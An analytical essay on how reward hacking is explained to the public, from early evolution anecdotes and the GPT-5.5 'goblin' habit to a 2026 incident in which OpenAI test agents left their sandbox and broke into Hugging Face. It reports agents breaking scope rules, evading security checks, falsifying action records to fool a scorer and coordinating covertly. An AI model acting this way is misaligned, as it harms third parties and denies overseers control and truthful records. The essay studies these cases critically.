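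The blog Boing Boing found the list through another blog, Kottke, and shared it with a general audience as an "incredibly fun-to-read document". Its writer compared machine learning systems to mischievous genies and thought some of their solutions so clever that it was hard not to suspect the systems of perverse motives. The post is comic, but if anything it overstates the systems' intelligence.

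As stories of reward hacking were retold, they lost details that help readers judge what happened. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers once scored GenProg's programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One program in the population deleted those files when it ran. The scoring function then gave perfect scores to that program and to all the others, which were still broken. Boing Boing's version says that GenProg "learns to delete the target output files", which makes one program's lucky result sound like a strategy of the whole system.

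A story about poisonous food changed in a similar way. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved simple neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat. They changed the safe objects at random in every generation so that evolution could not build the answers in. But they always alternated food and poison, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and reversed whatever had happened last time. Boing Boing turned this into a system that sorts pictures of mushrooms by odd and even numbers. Its version kept the shortcut but left out the random changes, which makes the researchers seem more careless than they were.

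By 2020 DeepMind had about 60 examples of reward hacking, and Krakovna and colleagues tried to explain in an article why people should take them seriously. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. They wrote that this is a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a new way to reach its objective, and a problem only for someone who wants the blocks stacked. They put the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts and was pivotal in its contest with Lee Sedol.

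Krakovna and colleagues also expected readers to dismiss some of the examples. In one, a simulated robot that was meant to walk exploited a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They conceded that such cases "may seem amusing but less interesting", since the real world has no simulator bugs. But they replied that the designer had unknowingly relied on a false assumption, and that designers of real systems do the same. Someone building a traffic system might assume that the routing software has no security holes, and a capable enough agent could find one. In 2020 they had no example of this from a deployed system, so their warning rested on an analogy.

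### Janelle Shane's earthworm

Janelle Shane, an optics researcher, did more than most people to make AI's failures funny to a wide audience. She had blogged about them since 2016. In 2019 she gave a TED talk and published a book, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, which uses cartoons and humorous experiments to explain how the algorithms work. She promoted both in *My TED talk on AI* (2019), a post on her blog, AI Weirdness.

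Shane began the talk, *The Danger of AI is Weirder Than You Think*, with middle-school programmers who had collected more than 1,600 ice cream flavor names and given them to an algorithm, which produced Pumpkin Trash Break and Peanut Butter Slime. She asked whether the AI was trying to kill people or trying to do what they had asked. In films, she said, AI goes wrong because it stops obeying, but real AI was "not nearly smart enough for that". She put its computing power at about that of an earthworm, or at most a single honeybee. She said it could identify a pedestrian in a picture but had no idea what a pedestrian was.

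She then described an AI that had to assemble robot parts into something that could get from one point to another. The AI built a tower, which fell over and landed at the destination. She said that "technically, it got to Point B" and that the danger of AI was that "it's going to do exactly what we ask it to do".

Shane's tower example accurately describes an AI given the wrong target, and it closely resembles what Sims had seen 25 years earlier. Within a minute or two of it, she also compares AI to an earthworm. That comparison explains why the AI could not rebel and could not guess what people had left unsaid, but the tower succeeded at the task as Shane had stated it. In her book, she likewise wrote both that the danger of AI is that it is not smart enough and that AI will do exactly what people tell it to do.

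Both ideas could be true of the systems of 2019. The program that built the tower did not know about walking, or about people who might prefer it. A program that knew these things and had a reason to use them might have built legs. Shane was also correcting a real mistake, since many in her audience probably knew AI mainly from films about killer robots.

Her examples can mislead when they are used to predict what better systems will do. A program that was better at imitating ice cream names would probably have produced more appetizing ones, so that failure was at least partly a lack of ability. But a better search for ways to reach Point B might only have found a taller tower. Anyone who remembered both as examples of incompetent machines would expect both problems to fade as systems improved.

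In *Please Don't Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, a Scientific American interview reprinted in a 2025 special edition, Shane later called it "almost a shame" that chatbots now wrote such coherent text. But she thought they still made the same kinds of mistakes. Her example was a giraffe born without spots at a Tennessee zoo in 2023, which image-labeling programs described as spotted because giraffes nearly always are. Like the pedestrian example, this was a failure of understanding.

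She explained false answers differently. She said that the models were trained "to sound correct and be probable", while people wanted them to retrieve correct information. The target was again the wrong one. Fluency made the mismatch more dangerous, because people trusted coherent text, and a system with the abilities of an earthworm could not have fooled them in that way. People had begun to sell AI-written guides to mushroom hunting that contained dangerous advice.

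In the interview she advised against using generative AI for anything where a correct answer mattered, but that advice is now dated. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 Max could fix most of the real software bugs in Cursor's test without looking up the answers. The earthworm comparison is even more dated. o3 could tell METR that its own plan did not fit the user's intention, so ignorance of what people wanted could not explain the plan.

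### Why the stories are easy to tell

These stories can be told in a sentence or two. In one entry on Krakovna's list, a robot arm that was supposed to slide a block across a table moved the table instead. The stories are also entertaining to watch. Lehman and colleagues linked to videos of the somersaulting creatures, DeepMind illustrated its article with animations, and Shane showed clips on stage.

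Most of the examples also hurt nobody, because they happened in a simulation, so they can be told as funny stories. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake a cable to bring an aircraft to a smooth stop on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot.

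The story also ends with a surprise. The listener expects a robot to walk, it falls over, and the teller reveals that falling over was a correct answer. In her talk, Shane does this with the word "technically". The joke depends on the measure, "average speed over ten simulated seconds", because without it the fall wouldn't count as an answer. But a picture of a falling robot is funny even without the measure, so a hurried writer would cut that detail first, leaving a story about a robot that could not walk. Shortening a story can therefore make reward hacking look like incompetence even when nobody who retold it believed that.

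### From a joke about evolution to headlines about cheating

Words like "cheat" were already common in the old anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues wrote that Sims's swimming creatures gave him "new ways for evolution to cheat", and they called the program that deleted GenProg's files a "rogue candidate". Hardly anyone would take those words literally, since evolution is only copying and selection.

In 2025 journalists also began using the verb "cheat" for language models, which can read the rules. Time reported Palisade's chess experiment that February as *When AI Thinks It Will Lose, It Sometimes Cheats, Study Finds*, and MIT Technology Review followed in March with *AI reasoning models can cheat to win chess games*. Time's headline attributes a thought and a motive to the model as well as an act. It also includes the fact that the model was losing, so a reader could learn that the AI was both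 poor at chess and good at getting round the game.

Coverage of Anthropic's reward-hacking study in November 2025 was darker, and Time used "turned evil" in its headline. The model did begin to deceive and sabotage, but the phrase implies rebellion and leaves out that the researchers had deliberately taught the model about hacks.

Headlines still used the verb "cheat" in 2026. The Next Web titled its report on the British government's tests *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, although the AI Security Institute did not mean the word to imply deceit. Such a headline does not fit the claim that the press treats reward hacking as incompetence, because cheating takes ability and knowledge of a rule. Readers of these stories may assume intent that the researchers had not established.

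### ChatGPT's goblins

The subject became funny again in April 2026, after OpenAI published the instructions for Codex, its coding tool. In them, OpenAI twice ordered the new GPT-5.5 model never to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Users had already noticed that the model called software bugs goblins, and the story spread quickly.

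OpenAI explained the habit on April 29 in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Its researchers had first measured it in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since that model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. "Goblin" may still have been rare after that increase, and OpenAI did not find it especially alarming at the time.

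The cause became clearer after GPT-5.4. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, and one of them, Nerdy, had instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI reasoned that the habit would have been spread more evenly if the model had simply picked up a fashion from the internet.

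OpenAI's researchers then used Codex to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature versions higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked. OpenAI had meant to reward playfulness but unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors, because they were an easy way to score well on it.

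OpenAI gave the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention these creatures, so the model mentions them more often. OpenAI then reuses some of the model's answers as examples for it to imitate in later training, which makes the mentions more common still. The researchers found many goblins and gremlins in the examples they had used for GPT-5.5.

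OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so Codex needed a written instruction.

OpenAI does not call any of this reward hacking, but it fits the broad definition. It has little in common with o3 copying an answer file, because the model broke no rule by mentioning a goblin and nothing suggests that it had a plan. The reward favored certain words, and training made them more frequent, much as training made the boat circle more often. "Accidental reinforcement" is a much better description than "cheating". Even "doing what it was rewarded for" describes only the Nerdy answers, since the goblins elsewhere had spread from those answers without being rewarded.

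*The goblins are the paperclips*, a forum essay published about a week later, develops this point furthest. The title refers to Bostrom's imagined machine that turns everything it can into paperclips. One objection to that story is that only a very sophisticated agent could cause such a catastrophe, and such an agent would be wary of creating successors it could not control. The essay replies that the goblins spread without any agent or strategic decision, so a narrow reward can affect behavior far outside its intended setting, however intelligent the model is. The essay concedes that this does not refute the objection, which concerns a different kind of failure.

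The essay's author also usefully warns that the cases that become stories are the easily noticed ones. OpenAI could find the goblins by searching for the word. A model that had become slightly overconfident because of a reward, or had changed how often it used a tool, would be harder to search for or joke about. The author thinks these hidden cases are probably much more common than the visible ones. That is plausible, but the goblin case doesn't show how common they are.

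### How the press explained the goblins

The essay's author complained that people had treated the goblins as a "quirky anecdote". Ten articles from nine outlets only partly support this complaint.

Only one of the ten articles covered the joke without explaining its cause. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* described the strange order and the memes about it, and its writer admitted that the reason was unclear. OpenAI had not yet given one when the article came out. Gizmodo's second article, *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, reported the faulty reward, how OpenAI had found it and how the habit had spread.

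The other outlets all published after the explanation, and all of them mentioned training or rewards, regardless of headline. The Decoder warned of "a deeper problem in AI training" in the rest of the headline to *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and gave the reward and the main figures in a few short paragraphs. Engadget put the cause in the headline of *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), went into more detail, and ended with "Keep AI weird, I say".

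Even the silliest coverage could include a sound explanation. VICE's *ChatGPT Just Got a Weird New List of Forbidden Topics (Including Gremlins)* called the goblins a "much sillier problem" than the others OpenAI faced, and its headline gives no hint of the cause. But its writer gave the optimization reading, concluding that the AI "wasn't glitching randomly" and was doing what its training had encouraged.

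Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT wouldn’t stop talking about ‘goblins’* comes closest to the incompetence reading. It opens by saying that AI makes mistakes, and mentions the "goblin glitch" alongside a case in which Claude deleted a company's database. Further down, it explains the feedback loop and says that the model had learned that "goblin" was helpful when it was not. Readers who stopped after the opening would not have learned that a reward was involved.

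Some outlets gave the cause and then lost hold of it:

- Landymore, in *OpenAI Strangely Concerned About Goblins*, an article for Futurism, quoted OpenAI on the reward. He then described such fixations as arising unpredictably from the huge body of data that models learn from, which is a different explanation and suggests that nobody could have traced the cause.
- PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* explained the reward but criticized the written order as a "band aid solution" that left the root cause in place. It did not mention that OpenAI had removed the reward. Its writer ended by calling the problem "a pretty minor gremlin".
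- Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributed the habit to human evaluators who preferred playful answers. OpenAI had described a reward signal for one personality and said nothing of evaluators' tastes.

Mother Jones focused more on the company than on the model. Its writer pointed out that OpenAI was asking for less regulation while admitting that it was still learning how its models worked. The article compared the goblins to when Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorized change, so the causes differ, but both cases raise the question of how well a company controls its product.

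Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) includes the same comparison and is the only one of the ten articles to apply the idea of reward hacking to the case. In it, Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, explained that a model may optimize for "nerdy" in a narrow way that nobody intended. He put more weight on user feedback than OpenAI did. He was mainly concerned that companies commit a data center to months of training and may learn only afterwards that the model picked up something unwanted. "We're lucky if it's goblins," he said, as opposed to white supremacy or information about chemical weapons.

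Much of the humor came from OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins", and the company's post explaining the episode included a command for users who wanted to "let the creatures run free". According to Gizmodo, some people suspected a publicity stunt, which an OpenAI employee denied. Journalists who treated the episode as a joke were partly following the company's lead, and they could find the cause in the same post.

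No content analysis of AI news seems to have measured how often stories about reward hacking use humor, call the event an error or describe the machine as an agent with intentions. Ten articles about one harmless habit are not enough to estimate this, especially since the company had published a clear explanation that any reporter could copy. Coverage could be quite different for a hack that nobody had explained or that did real damage.

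## How the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026 was explained to the public

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws when the agents got out of a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before it knew who was behind it, and OpenAI (2026) admitted on July 21 that its models were responsible. On August 26, OpenAI published a longer account and METR published an independent investigation, in which METR judged that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test would score them.

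In the five weeks before those reports, journalists and outside experts had to rely mainly on what the two companies chose to disclose. OpenAI said in its first statement that the models had broken in to get the answers to the test. Many of the public explanations date from that period, so METR's findings can be used to check them.

### What METR found

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Some tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), agents that were mostly stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about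 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

By then the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using the flaw. But they had read the paper describing the test, and concluded that a scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that got its flag the wrong way. Many of them spent days looking for ways to fool that scorer, and the attack grew out of this search. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. About 60 percent were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 percent were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

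The agents misjudged the scorer, which in OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. They could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the agents had gained nothing in score. It named reward hacking as a primary driver of the incident and illustrated the idea with an animation of the boat-racing game from 2016, although the boat's hack, unlike the agents', had earned points. METR had seen smaller cases of hacks that earned nothing, in which models wrote code to read answers that did not exist.

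The instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote that the attack was out of scope, but that the task was impossible, its peers were taking part in the attack, and it should continue.

These findings have limits. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and had no time to check its classification of motives closely. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg's experiments also suggest that reasoning text is weak evidence of motive. The conclusion about the scorer is firmer than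 the percentages because it also fits what the agents did. They built tools to falsify records of their own actions, which wouldn't have helped them find answers but would have helped them fool a scorer that read the records.

### The argument over "rogue"

The rebellion reading reached the public mainly through the word "rogue". The German broadcaster DW ran the news as *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), and Newsday ran the Associated Press version as *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Cameron (2026) wrote in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that the agent "ran amok". Two weeks later, The Week asked in *Rogue AI* (2026) whether people had lost control, and described OpenAI's technology as having "a mind of its own".

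The first three headlines attribute the idea to OpenAI, but its statement of July 21 does not contain the word "rogue". OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and went to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal", which is close to the optimization reading. The headlines recast this excessive focus as revolt. Some outlets combined the two readings. NYU's *What Went Wrong* also has "Went Rogue" in its title, but in it the computer scientist Justin Cappos explained that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers train them not to.

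Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, published the same day as Cameron's article, took a middle position. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told the magazine that the agent had not gone rogue, because it had done what someone asked it to do, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, as long as nobody took it to mean that the model had developed malicious goals.

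Other writers used a stricter definition of "rogue AI". Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, cited Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a true rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank FAI, called the incident an early example of AI that had "gone rogue", but pointed out that the models had kept running on OpenAI's computers throughout.

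These people largely agreed about what had happened, and much of their argument was over which events deserve the word.

| Meaning of "rogue" | Who applied it, and how | Fit with METR's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Departing from the assigned task | Woodward, who rejected the word | Fits in part: the agents still sought a pass, but broke the rule about how to get one |
| Acting far outside what the makers intended | Hobbhahn, who accepted the word | Fits |
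| Having malicious aims of its own | Hobbhahn, who rejected this sense | Little evidence of malice |
| Escaping its servers and evading human control | Hammond, who did not count this incident | Mostly does not fit |

The last row needs some care because the agents showed little regard for human control, but there is hardly any sign that they were trying to escape it. They evaded automated security checks at both companies, and a few gave misleading descriptions to harmful files they sent to Hugging Face. None told a person what was going on, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. However, when agents tampered with records, their stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, and they very rarely wrote about hiding from people.

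### The argument over blame

The human-error explanation began as a reply to the headlines. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley said that people had created a test that measured success by whether the model reached an objective, relaxed some of the usual controls and underestimated the model. He compared this to asking a dog to fetch a ball with the garden gate open. He said that nobody would call the dog rogue for going to the park down the road if the easiest ball to find was there.

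The computer scientist Cal Newport blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness". He cited a Financial Times report that the company had trained its models increasingly aggressively to catch up with Anthropic and had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the intrusion, and that talk of autonomous machines was convenient for a company that had neglected those practices. In September, *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (Bolt, 2026) brought this explanation to readers of the conservative site Townhall.

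Facts that emerged in August support much of this. OpenAI disclosed that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board. They had the affected system rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and then allowed testing to resume. Agents had a new board running by July 8.

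The test's design made things worse. It included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Eryk Salvaggio complained in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* that OpenAI had given the models "a task with no answer, and no way to quit". The ImpossibleBench experiments offer some support for that complaint, since GPT-5 cheated far less in them once it could report a faulty task and stop.

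But some of the human-error accounts fit the evidence poorly. A dog does not know that the park is off limits, whereas the agents wrote that Hugging Face was. Newport argued that breaking into servers was exactly what such systems were for, although the instructions confined each agent to one flaw in one program. He also put the attack down to the unpredictability of language models. If that were the main cause, the agents should have gone off in many directions, but more than 90 percent of the 533 that were already active on the board joined the attack. Salvaggio had a better explanation. He pointed out that 1,200 agents are really one model run 1,200 times, so they are likely to make the same mistake together. (Strictly there were two models, but one of them accounted for about 95 percent of the agents.)

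OpenAI's security mistakes explain how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face, and its training partly explains why they tried. The company found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. The human-error and optimization readings are therefore compatible, as long as the error includes what OpenAI rewarded as well as its security mistakes.

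Several critics thought the language shifted the blame. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* that the companies seemed to be blaming the model instead of admitting that the experiment had gone wrong. The mathematician Ann Dooms, in a column republished by her university, VUB, wrote that OpenAI had encouraged people to describe the models in human terms. The criticism is unfair if it concerns the word "rogue", which OpenAI's first statement did not use for the models, but it is fairer about the emphasis. In the passages on the attack, OpenAI attributes almost every action to the models and presents its own decision to switch off its usual filters as part of the method.

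In November, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, extended the objection to the words "autonomous" and "misaligned". With state and federal investigations under way, they warned that investigators who focused on the models' behavior instead of management's decisions would be building the company's defense for it. OpenAI had used "misaligned" in August. The word is technically useful because it distinguishes a system that pursues the wrong target from one that is merely weak, but it leaves out whoever trained the model. A writer can name both the model and its developer, for example by saying that OpenAI trained a model that would break rules to pass a test.

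### Was it staged, and was it skillful?

Some of the disagreements were about facts, and the later reports can settle a few of them.

Some people claimed that the affair was a publicity stunt. In *Going rogue*, Olle Häggström reported that a Swedish robotics professor had suggested this in an interview, and that an academic computer scientist had written to him to defend the idea. The order of events makes it very unlikely, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI said anything. Outside investigators also later read the agents' transcripts, and OpenAI published an account of warning signs it had missed, which was bad publicity.

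A milder claim was that the event was real but OpenAI had presented it to its own advantage. Heather Ceylan, the security chief at the software company Box, said that OpenAI got to display a frightening capability while appearing responsible. The title of the July statement, in which the two companies "partner to address" the incident, is good evidence for this.

A critic could call the announcement "marketing" and still take the event seriously. In Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called it a "masterclass in branding and marketing" because she thought it hid how serious the break-in was. She had expected someone to go to prison. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilled into the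 neighborhood, and said nobody would marvel at the chemical. Others thought the danger was inflated. Karl Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, found the event fascinating as automation but traced it to human decisions. The law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that hype would steer regulators toward the wrong fixes.

Only one of the main interpretations concerned the agents' ability. The Next Web ran the headline "The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind and more ...". The comparison came from TechCrunch, which likened the agents to a bear that tries every cooler in a campsite until one opens. The agents made about 17,600 attempts over four and a half days, most of which failed. Security researchers said the techniques were old and the attack was very noisy, and that Hugging Face's systems detected it but didn't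 raise the alarm loudly enough.

The article's most dismissive quotation, that "the front door was left open", came from a researcher discussing four accounts on other services that the agents had also used. Hugging Face itself was harder to enter, and agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in its software, according to OpenAI's August account. Woodward was probably closest to the truth when he said that the agent had invented no wholly new kind of attack but had combined several weaknesses and kept going.

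Wijk and colleagues describe agents that were both formidable and clumsy. They divided up the work and reached some goals that a single agent probably could not have reached. They also got in each other's way and built confident theories on very little data. One agent announced a plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent. Wijk and colleagues warn that their AI tools may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

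Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had called the agents in the attack a "civilization". It suggested that their messages looked eerily human partly because models communicate in English. Eoin Higgins's look back at the coverage, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), criticized Patel and Representative Ted Lieu, who had written that the agents chose a leader and had "kamikaze" members. Lieu's wording was lurid, but some agents did coordinate hundreds of others, and some did ruin their own chances of passing to gather information for the group. Higgins, however, understated what happened when he wrote that the agents had coordinated as instructed, since OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

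Comparing the agents to a bear opening a cooler implies that they were not cunning, but not that they were ineffective, since the bear succeeds. Nico Waisman, a security executive quoted by The Next Web, said that the agent was noisy because nobody had asked it to be quiet. On that view, the noise reflects the agent's goal and is weak evidence about how skilled it was.

The agents did misunderstand how OpenAI's scorer worked. An agent that understood it would have handed in its flag and had no reason to attack Hugging Face. It would still have cheated, but it would have done less harm. The misunderstanding did not make the agents less dangerous, because they were capable enough to act on it.

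It is still unclear whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack. Khlaaf was sure that ordinary good practice would have prevented it. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune that developers had long expected an incident like this and that the best scientists and engineers still did not know how to prevent one. They may have been discussing different problems. Training a capable model not to look for a way out is an unsolved research problem, but isolating a test properly is ordinary engineering, and the signs that OpenAI missed in May suggest that it could have done much better. METR did not examine the safeguards, so its report cannot settle the question.

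### "It only did what it was told"

Several people who wanted to calm the public said that the models had simply pursued the task OpenAI gave them. Alexander accepted much of this and listed mitigating factors, including that the test was about hacking and that OpenAI had removed some of the usual guardrails. But he argued that an AI doing what it was told is "how misalignment was always going to work". Bostrom's imagined paperclip maximizer also does only what it was told, which is to make paperclips.

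Häggström replied to Buckley in much the same way. He found little or nothing to dispute in Buckley's account of the events, but argued that if "didn't go rogue" also describes the hypothetical machine that destroys the world to make paperclips, the phrase is no reason to relax.

But the claim that the agents only did what they were told is not literally true. Alexander assumed that the instructions had not mentioned breaking into other companies. They may not have, but they limited each agent to a single flaw in its assigned program, which ruled out the attack. The agents disregarded this limit in pursuit of a passing score, much as o3 kept planning hacks after METR had told it not to cheat, so the problem was not that they took their instructions too literally. Hobbhahn had made this point in July, when he said that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

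The claim is more accurate if it refers to training. OpenAI had rewarded its models for completing tasks and had unintentionally reinforced some of their cheating. Read this way, the claim describes the danger, because a written rule may not restrain a model whose training has favored getting the result.

Häggström's account, in which the model was still trying to maximize its score, is slightly too simple, because some agents gave up what they saw as their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. OpenAI believes that this unauthorized cooperation grew out of training that taught agents to work in teams. If so, the habit spread beyond its intended setting, and maximizing a single score doesn't explain everything the agents did.

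The paperclip comparison also suggests a machine that stops at nothing. Alexander asked whether the AI would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers. In the one relevant case in METR's report, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. A different agent refused to join the attack because the attack was malicious. These were rare exceptions, but they show that the agents' training had left some restraints in place. Alexander also asked whether the AI would resist being switched off, which the investigation did not cover.

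People also drew different conclusions from the phrase. Buckley used it to argue that malice was not involved, but still warned that more capable systems would exploit whatever people failed to anticipate, a prediction Häggström shares. Newport concluded that nothing "fundamentally surprising or scary" had happened and that most people had little to worry about. The lack of malice supports Buckley's conclusion much better than Newport's, because how much harm the agents could do depended on what they could break into and how long they kept trying, neither of which requires ill will.

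Casey Newton's Platformer article *A big week for AI denialism* responded to people who dismissed the attack, mainly on the social network Bluesky. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Some people had told him that the attack was marketing, some that a system without agency was nothing to worry about, and some that the models were only echoing science fiction in their training data. He replied that a company whose servers are under attack will not care much whether the attacker is sentient. He also argued that the attack showed both that AI companies are responsible for their models and that they do not fully control them.

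METR's findings support him over the user who wrote that the only intent came from the prompt, because the prompt excluded what the agents did. "Denialism" fairly describes the belief that nothing had really happened, but not the views of Khlaaf or Gebru, who accepted that the attack was real and thought OpenAI should be held accountable for it.

### Few jokes and little doubt about ability

The Hugging Face case fits poorly with the idea that the public misreads reward hacking as incompetence. Hardly any of the coverage was comic. The Associated Press joked that James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, had warned everyone, but it also described a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who fear human extinction. One reader of Newport's essay did call it "amusing" that the AI had tried to copy someone else's answer, but another brought up the paperclip maximizer.

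The main critics disagreed about whether the models had intended anything, what to call the incident and who should answer for it. They did not argue that the models were too weak to be dangerous, and even those who thought the attack crude accepted that it had worked. The most common misreading in the headlines was that the models had rebelled, which exaggerates their independence and, if anything, their ability.

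The difference from the boat is probably due largely to what people could see. A burning boat going in circles looks like failure, and people need an explanation to see the success. In July the public learned first that an AI had broken into a company, which already looked like an achievement. The ridiculous part, that the agents already had their flags and didn't need to attack Hugging Face, came out five weeks later in two long technical reports. If it had come out first, people might have joked about the intrusion more readily.

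When people talked about incompetence in this case, they meant OpenAI's, not the model's. That explanation can comfort an audience, much as laughing at a clumsy machine does, if it suggests that more careful staff would have solved the problem. Better isolation and monitoring might well have stopped this attack, but Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor interviewed by Live Science, warned that containment becomes harder to guarantee as models get better at the skills such tests measure. The same precautions may therefore not be enough for a more capable model that still breaks rules to pass the test.

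## What people infer about ability from a strange failure

The CoastRunners boat looked stupid when it failed to steer toward the finish, which a child could have done. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something few people could do, and they looked formidable. Both came from training that had rewarded the wrong thing. One explanation for these impressions, from research on how people judge AI, is that people rate a machine's performance by how hard the task would be for a person.

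### Easy for people, easy for machines

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term "human projection" for people's tendency to expect an AI to find the same tasks easy that they do. People who project therefore take failure at an easy task as strong evidence of low ability, and success at a hard one as strong evidence of high ability. In an article from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux said that people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes".

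Their model of the habit has two parts. In the first, an observer gives each agent a single level of ability and each task a single level of difficulty, and expects success to become likelier with ability and less likely with difficulty. Designers of school tests use models like this to grade pupils, and they work well for people. In the second part, the observer doesn't know how hard a task is for an AI, and so leans on how hard it is for a person:

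perceived difficulty = λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

The degree of projection, λ, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the observer judges the AI's tasks exactly as if a person were doing them.

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82 percent of them. It missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everybody got right, so difficulty for humans did not predict its performance.

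Participants still used a problem's difficulty for people to predict how ChatGPT would do. In the study, 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person had done on various problems, and 911 others predicted how ChatGPT had done. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, predicted success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve around 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones.

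The slope may be gentler for ChatGPT because participants assumed that machines are better at mathematics overall, while still ranking the problems just as they would for a person. The participants who were most optimistic about other people's mathematics produced nearly the same slope, at 3.5 points, so the gentler slope need not mean that people project only in part.

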